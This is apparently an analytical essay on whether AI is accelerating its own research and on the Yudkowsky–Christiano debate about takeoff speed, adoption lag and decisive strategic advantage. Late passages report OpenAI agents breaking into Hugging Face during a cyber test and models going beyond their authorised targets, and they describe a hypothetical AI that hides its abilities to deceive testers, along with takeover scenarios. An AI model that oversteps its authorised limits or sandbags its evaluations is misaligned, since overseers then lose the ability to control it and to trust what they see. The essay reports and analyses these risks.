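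Other signs from inside OpenAI suggest that agents are doing useful work. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main technical help channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

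### How much faster are single tasks?

Researchers who have timed programmers with and without AI have found much smaller gains than programmers report. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

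Those programmers were using models from early 2025. In METR's newer data, published in its *February 2026 progress report*, programmers who came back from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become reluctant to work without AI and some held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. This kind of trial therefore gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

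Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that the numbers came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and that METR regarded the poll answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

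Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic was developing AI 12 times as fast. If 55% of the company's work went 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, all the work together would go only twice as fast. People may also overstate the time AI saves by counting work they would not have done without it. Someone who uses AI to make an elaborate chart in an hour might say it saved two weeks, although without AI they would have made a simpler chart or none.

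Speed also matters less if people have to correct the result. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out cases where the classifier could not tell whether the agent had succeeded, and these may include much of the work that depends on judgement.

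### Has Anthropic's progress really doubled?

METR's November report is the best evidence so far about overall progress. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

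They relied partly on the benchmark index that showed a 1.9-fold speed-up. This is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks added, so its scores are not directly comparable with public scores.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If compute kept growing at its old rate and had supplied half of earlier progress, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. That would be a big change for a company whose AI mostly assists people instead of working alone.

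METR guesses that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. That share of the rise from 1 to 1.9 would take the pace to about 1.7, which roughly agrees with what Anthropic had reported. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in that card and at about 1.7 in a later one for Haiku 5.5. METR's number is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

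The timing makes AI's role harder to judge. The acceleration seems to have started in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. So either AI helped mainly as an assistant at first, or something else caused much of the early acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

The reasoning models of 2024 show that a new method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to those models. A similar advance inside Anthropic could explain part of the speed-up that METR measured. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

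Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents fall short of METR's trend on real research tasks doesn't directly contradict METR's report on Anthropic. AI could speed up a company's research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it failed at long ones.

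*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. This is a guess, and it is about engineering rather than overall progress, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling holds for the whole industry.

Many people who follow AI closely had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

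Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is likely very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also called for a pause. His view always allowed for progress this fast, since he expected AI to accelerate research more and more. But such fast progress leaves far less time to respond than people usually imagine when they hear "slow takeoff".

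### Can the loop keep itself going?

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. If it made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and never became more helpful, each year would bring 1.7 years of progress at the old rate, indefinitely. For the loop to sustain itself in Tadepalli's sense, progress has to keep accelerating even with no growth in compute or human researchers. METR did not observe Anthropic under those conditions, so its report can't show that the loop is sustaining itself.

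Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Like Tadepalli, they distinguish between AI becoming able to do more research tasks and AI becoming cheaper to run. They concentrate on measuring elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. If a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research only slightly, and that speedup improves AI by much less than 1%, each cycle adds less than the last.

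In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In a simple model, a self-sustaining loop turns every gain into another gain of the same size. A loop with a fifth of that strength turns a gain of 1 into 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 in total. At half strength the total is 2, at nine tenths it is 10, and at full strength it has no limit. Small increases in strength therefore add little to the total at first but a great deal near the threshold. Regular measurements would show the total climbing before the loop reached the threshold, unless its strength rose very quickly.

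Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's report has weakened that claim, although the acceleration is clearest in models the public can't test. His other arguments don't depend on that claim. He thinks each improvement in AI will speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, describes a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because models that produce explosions also assume that ideas get harder to find.

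Another model, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares AI research to picking apples. AI can pick any apple up to a certain height, and people have to pick the rest. Tadepalli notes that the model treats AI labour as abundant, so AI would quickly clear the apples within its reach. A new system that reached a little higher could cause a burst of discoveries, followed by slower progress until the next system arrived. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is partly such a burst, extrapolating from it would overestimate future progress.

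The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how much AI can achieve. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics where AI has recently improved very fast, because a system can find many easy gains through enormous persistence. The comparison seems to fit best for problems with a quick and reliable test, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for deciding which experiments to run on a very large model, because each test uses a lot of compute and can give ambiguous results.

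There is some evidence that compute is scarce even at the richest companies. In August OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that more AI researchers would have to compete for the same chips. But METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that compute, data or a lack of new algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

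METR's report also roughly indicates how often Anthropic produces a new model, which affects how quickly any gains could build on each other. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, or one every month or two. However, training runs can overlap, so a finished model may not have helped much with the next one. Ord wants laboratories to publish the time from one model to a successor it helped to build, which could be considerably longer.

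## Would smooth capability growth give the world a gradual transition?

An AI laboratory can finish a new model every month or two, but a hospital or a building firm can't change how it works that often. AI's effect on the world depends on how quickly people adopt it as well as how quickly it improves. Slow adoption can spread the effect of a sudden breakthrough over many years. Steady improvement can also have an abrupt effect if little changes until AI reaches a certain level of capability.

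### Deployment lag

Deployment lag is the time between when a system is built and when most of its potential users adopt it. According to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026), the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or six percentage points a year. If a breakthrough raised output by half at any firm that adopted it, and firms of average size adopted it at that pace, it would add about three percentage points a year to growth and take more than 16 years to reach every firm.

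Many AI researchers expect a very long lag. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the 69-year gap is unreliable, but wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

Christiano expects the lag to shrink as AI improves. Present systems are slow to deploy and very powerful ones will be fast, so he thinks there will be systems in between that take an intermediate time. This is plausible, since an AI that can learn a job the way a new employee does should need less help fitting into a business.

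Even if new systems reach most users sooner, ordinary products may fall further behind the best prototypes. If AI's ability doubles every year and new systems take five years to reach most users, the best prototypes are five doublings ahead of the AI in common use, or 32 times as capable. If ability comes to double every three months and the lag falls to two years, they are eight doublings ahead, or 256 times as capable. For the transition to stay gradual, the lag has to shrink by at least the same factor as the doubling time.

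The gap could not grow like this if developers needed customers to improve their systems. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which took so long partly because each version needed field trials to gather data for the next. This constraint applies more to driving than to programming or mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work in the laboratory.

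### Regulation and the last 1% of a job

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much of the economy would be open to AI. Yudkowsky thinks the main obstacles are laws and bureaucracies. He argues that flawless machine translation would not remove the barriers to trade and migration, because most of them have nothing to do with language, and that laws against building houses would apply to AI too. He suggested that the company whose AI ends the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car by then, but that regulators would have taken a few more years to approve it.

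Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably already be common by then, so the question was whether developers could send improvements to cars on the road. He also listed things AI could help people make, including solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

A few permissive countries might not be enough at first to double world output in four years, which takes growth of 19% a year. If countries producing a fifth of world output allowed everything and the rest kept growing at 3%, the permissive ones would have to grow at 83% a year to reach that rate. They could still become rich and powerful very quickly, which might persuade the others to change their laws.

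Automating some jobs saves labour costs only when AI can do the whole job. If a lorry needs a driver on board for 1% of its journey, its owner still pays for the driver's whole day. The owner therefore saves nothing on wages as the software improves from doing half the driving to doing 99%, and saves the driver's full wage only when it can do the rest. Economic output could therefore jump when steadily improving software reaches full automation.

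Christiano expects people to be only a modest help by the time they leave a process altogether, so removing them changes little. The lorry owner could replace the driver with someone who takes over remotely when needed. If each lorry needed help a tenth of the time, one operator could in principle look after ten lorries. If that fell to 1% of the time, one operator could look after a hundred. The wage bill would then fall gradually. Yudkowsky thought this account poorly described how people left competitive Go or how horses left road transport. Christiano's account seems to work best where people can split the remaining work into small pieces and share it out.

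Even where machines replace people abruptly, the gains may arrive slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others, will limit the growth from AI. In their preliminary estimates for key US sectors, machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automating a task helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' rate. At that difference, a machine that starts out as good as the worker it replaces would be about a third better than the worker after ten years.

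Software already seems to have weak links. According to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same would raise releases by 30%. That share is believable, since people also have to decide what to build, test it and maintain it. The download figure suggests that demand is another limit, since people don't want more programs just because programmers can write them faster.

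### Two predictions about output

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In 2021 he thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and he still expected output to double over four years, as in his definition of a slow takeoff. He estimated that Google alone was already about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers together making up 10 or 20%.

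Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its trend until an abrupt end. He thinks it returns to its path after most disturbances because many institutions and habits hold it there. An AI that could build its own advanced machinery would not need those institutions' permission. He regarded 10% growth as hard to achieve, and only half seriously imagined a language model bringing it about by persuading voters on Twitter to allow more housing and open borders.

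| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World growth before the end of the takeoff | Well above 10% a year | Probably close to its trend |
| AI revenue | Probably trillions of dollars a year | Possibly large, mainly where regulation is light |
| The decisive system | A slightly better version of a very profitable technology | Perhaps a prototype from outside the main area of investment |
| Public reaction | Everyone can see that something extraordinary is happening | Many people are privately nervous, but institutions carry on |

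Yudkowsky's view is compatible with fast growth, but he said that if AI clearly caused a year of 10% growth, and the world was not just recovering from a recession, events would look much more like Christiano's prediction. Christiano could win the bet they discussed in any year, but Yudkowsky could never collect his winnings, because he would win only when nobody was left to pay him.

### What the economy shows so far

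The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, about the same rate as before ChatGPT was released.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster, but the most striking recent figures are unconfirmed. The confirmed figures in the table come from OpenAI's finance chief, quoted in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). The others come from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026), *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) and the Reuters report on Anthropic's revenue.

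| Company | Date | Revenue at an annual rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company figure |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | Company figure |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source, unconfirmed |

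The two OpenAI reports from 2026 would imply a rise of about 75% in under seven weeks, so they may not measure the same thing. Even on the highest figures, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of the roughly $117 trillion world economy.

At that size, even very rapid growth in AI barely changes world output. OpenAI's confirmed revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. The table shows what would happen if the combined $135 billion tripled every year, all of it counted as extra output, and the rest of the economy grew at 3% a year.

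| Years from now | AI revenue | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 trillion | 3.2% |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 3.7% |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | 4.9% |
| 4 | $11 trillion | 8.5% |
| 5 | $33 trillion | 18% |
| 6 | $98 trillion | 41% |

This is an illustration, and revenue is unlikely to triple six times in a row. Such growth would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but it would look normal for two or three years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* warned of this pattern. Ordinary growth today is therefore almost no evidence for either man's prediction.

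Investment is better evidence, and it favours Christiano. In 2021 he expected spending on AI and its hardware to reach trillions of dollars before takeoff, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. The four largest spenders planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Soon after his 2021 remark, Yudkowsky added that the dangerous prototype could appear off to one side of even a trillion-dollar industry, so he can accept the spending without giving up his prediction about how AI development ends. He also said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as AI for coding. The growth in that market fits his view of where AI can earn money quickly.

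### When outsiders see only the released models

Outsiders can see a jump even when a laboratory's models improve steadily. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a laboratory that released nothing for six months would appear to gain seven points at once with its next release, about as much as the first reasoning models added to the record.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect such gaps. Turning a prototype into a product takes time, so the best prototypes will be well ahead of anything on sale. Operators may also hide a dangerous ability that isn't yet good enough for their purpose, because showing it would attract unwelcome attention.

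A company can release a model while withholding some of its capabilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that at first only a group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners, could use the model for advanced cyber work. Defenders would get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

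Everything else arrived much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised the model to all paying ChatGPT users within days of its launch on 3 September. A security team that judged Astra by the public version would underestimate what AI could already do to its systems. The team would experience a jump when it joined the programme, or when an attacker obtained an equally capable model without the restrictions.

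Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* says subscribers and outside developers could use it immediately, at prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam test and cost less than a third as much to run. Skipping a version therefore led to only a small rise in that score, but a large drop in cost. The gap of about two months was too short for much progress to build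 up out of public view.

InfoCity also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that both Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Within about ten weeks, a cybersecurity ability first seen in OpenAI's most expensive model had spread to its everyday model, Sol, which costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. The public can't fully use that ability while the filters work. If somebody found a reliable way around them, much of it could become available in a day, even if OpenAI had developed it gradually.

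### Can a small lead decide a conflict?

Military strength often depends on thresholds. Suppose a country faces 1,000 nuclear warheads and its defences improve steadily, from stopping 90% of them to 99% and then 99.9%. The number that get through falls from 100 to 10 and then to 1. Each improvement cuts the number by the same factor, but a government that would never risk losing a hundred cities might consider risking one. Its enemies would have reason to worry before the last improvement was complete.

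Political reactions can have thresholds too. Yudkowsky pointed out that a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was no attack a tenth as deadly that produced a tenth of the response.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world without a large discontinuity. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

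He starts from how quickly military technology went out of date. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough to win then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times as fast.

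Kokotajlo then argues that a project could keep such a lead. Spies and careless employees would not leak information 100 times faster just because research sped up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors might be patient too, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year when he wrote.

Contrary to a common objection, the leader could pull ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, if it kept its own secret and used everybody else's. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine rivals make ten each and publish them all. After three years the leader can use 306 discoveries and each rival 270. The leader has made only 12% of the total, but its 36 secret discoveries equal nearly five months of the rivals' combined progress.

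The rivals would presumably stop publishing once they noticed, or share their work only with each other. Kokotajlo doubts that such a coalition would succeed, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade is. He adds that a successful coalition would be a single project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but an alliance of many governments is much less alarming than one company acting alone, even if few people would control either.

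Christiano objected that if a system could give its owner a decisive advantage, somebody could have spent less on an earlier one, gained a large military advantage and used it against the eventual leader. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes everybody can control the strongest AI they can build. It also assumes that an AI from six months earlier would have most of the later one's military value, which he doubts if the later one has improved itself.

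The historical analogy is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's case. Most of his examples predate nuclear weapons, which let a country that is far behind do terrible damage to one that is far ahead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world, although he would answer that being able to do so is different from doing it.

His numbers also leave little margin. In his scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months. At 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years of earlier progress, although he gives 15 to 150. The lead reaches the thirty years he considers sufficient only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as before. His conclusion that continuous progress does not rule out a decisive advantage still seems right, but the advantage depends on both very fast progress and very good secrecy.

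### Learning from early failures

If Christiano is right, people will be able to learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, but the outcome will depend on many companies and countries, none of them in full control. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that in a sudden takeoff, whoever builds the AI first could at least do everything right without persuading anyone else, if they already knew how.

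Yudkowsky doubts that people would learn much even from a gradual transition. He cites Covid as a fairly smooth and predictable crisis in which governments still did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. He also thinks early warnings may look like good news. An AI that only partly understands its situation might avoid some things its operators would object to, and they would conclude that it was well behaved.

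A capable AI might also hide what it could do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem less able than it is for the year it takes to get there. Observers would see progress slow down and then jump without warning. Testers can learn from a weaker system's failure only if the stronger system will fail in a similar way, which no longer holds once an AI has started to deceive them.

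OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers some evidence for each side. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills, as Fortune described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the kind of learning Christiano expects. But GPT-6.1 Astra then failed to stay reliably within its limits in internal tests, so what had worked for one model did not fully carry over to the next. OpenAI noticed the problem before release and shelved the model only about two months after the attack, so it had little time to learn from it.

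Confidence in gradual progress can be dangerous. A company that expects small disasters before large ones may treat the absence of a small disaster as evidence that its next model is safe. That inference is reasonable only if the model is a modest step beyond the last one and failures would be visible. They may not be visible, because laboratories that hide their best systems to protect a lead will probably hide those systems' failures too.

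Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should make governments change their plans. The two triggers they suggest are an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first once a model is public, but they depend on the laboratories for evidence of the second, and laboratories may not want to share such figures with competitors.
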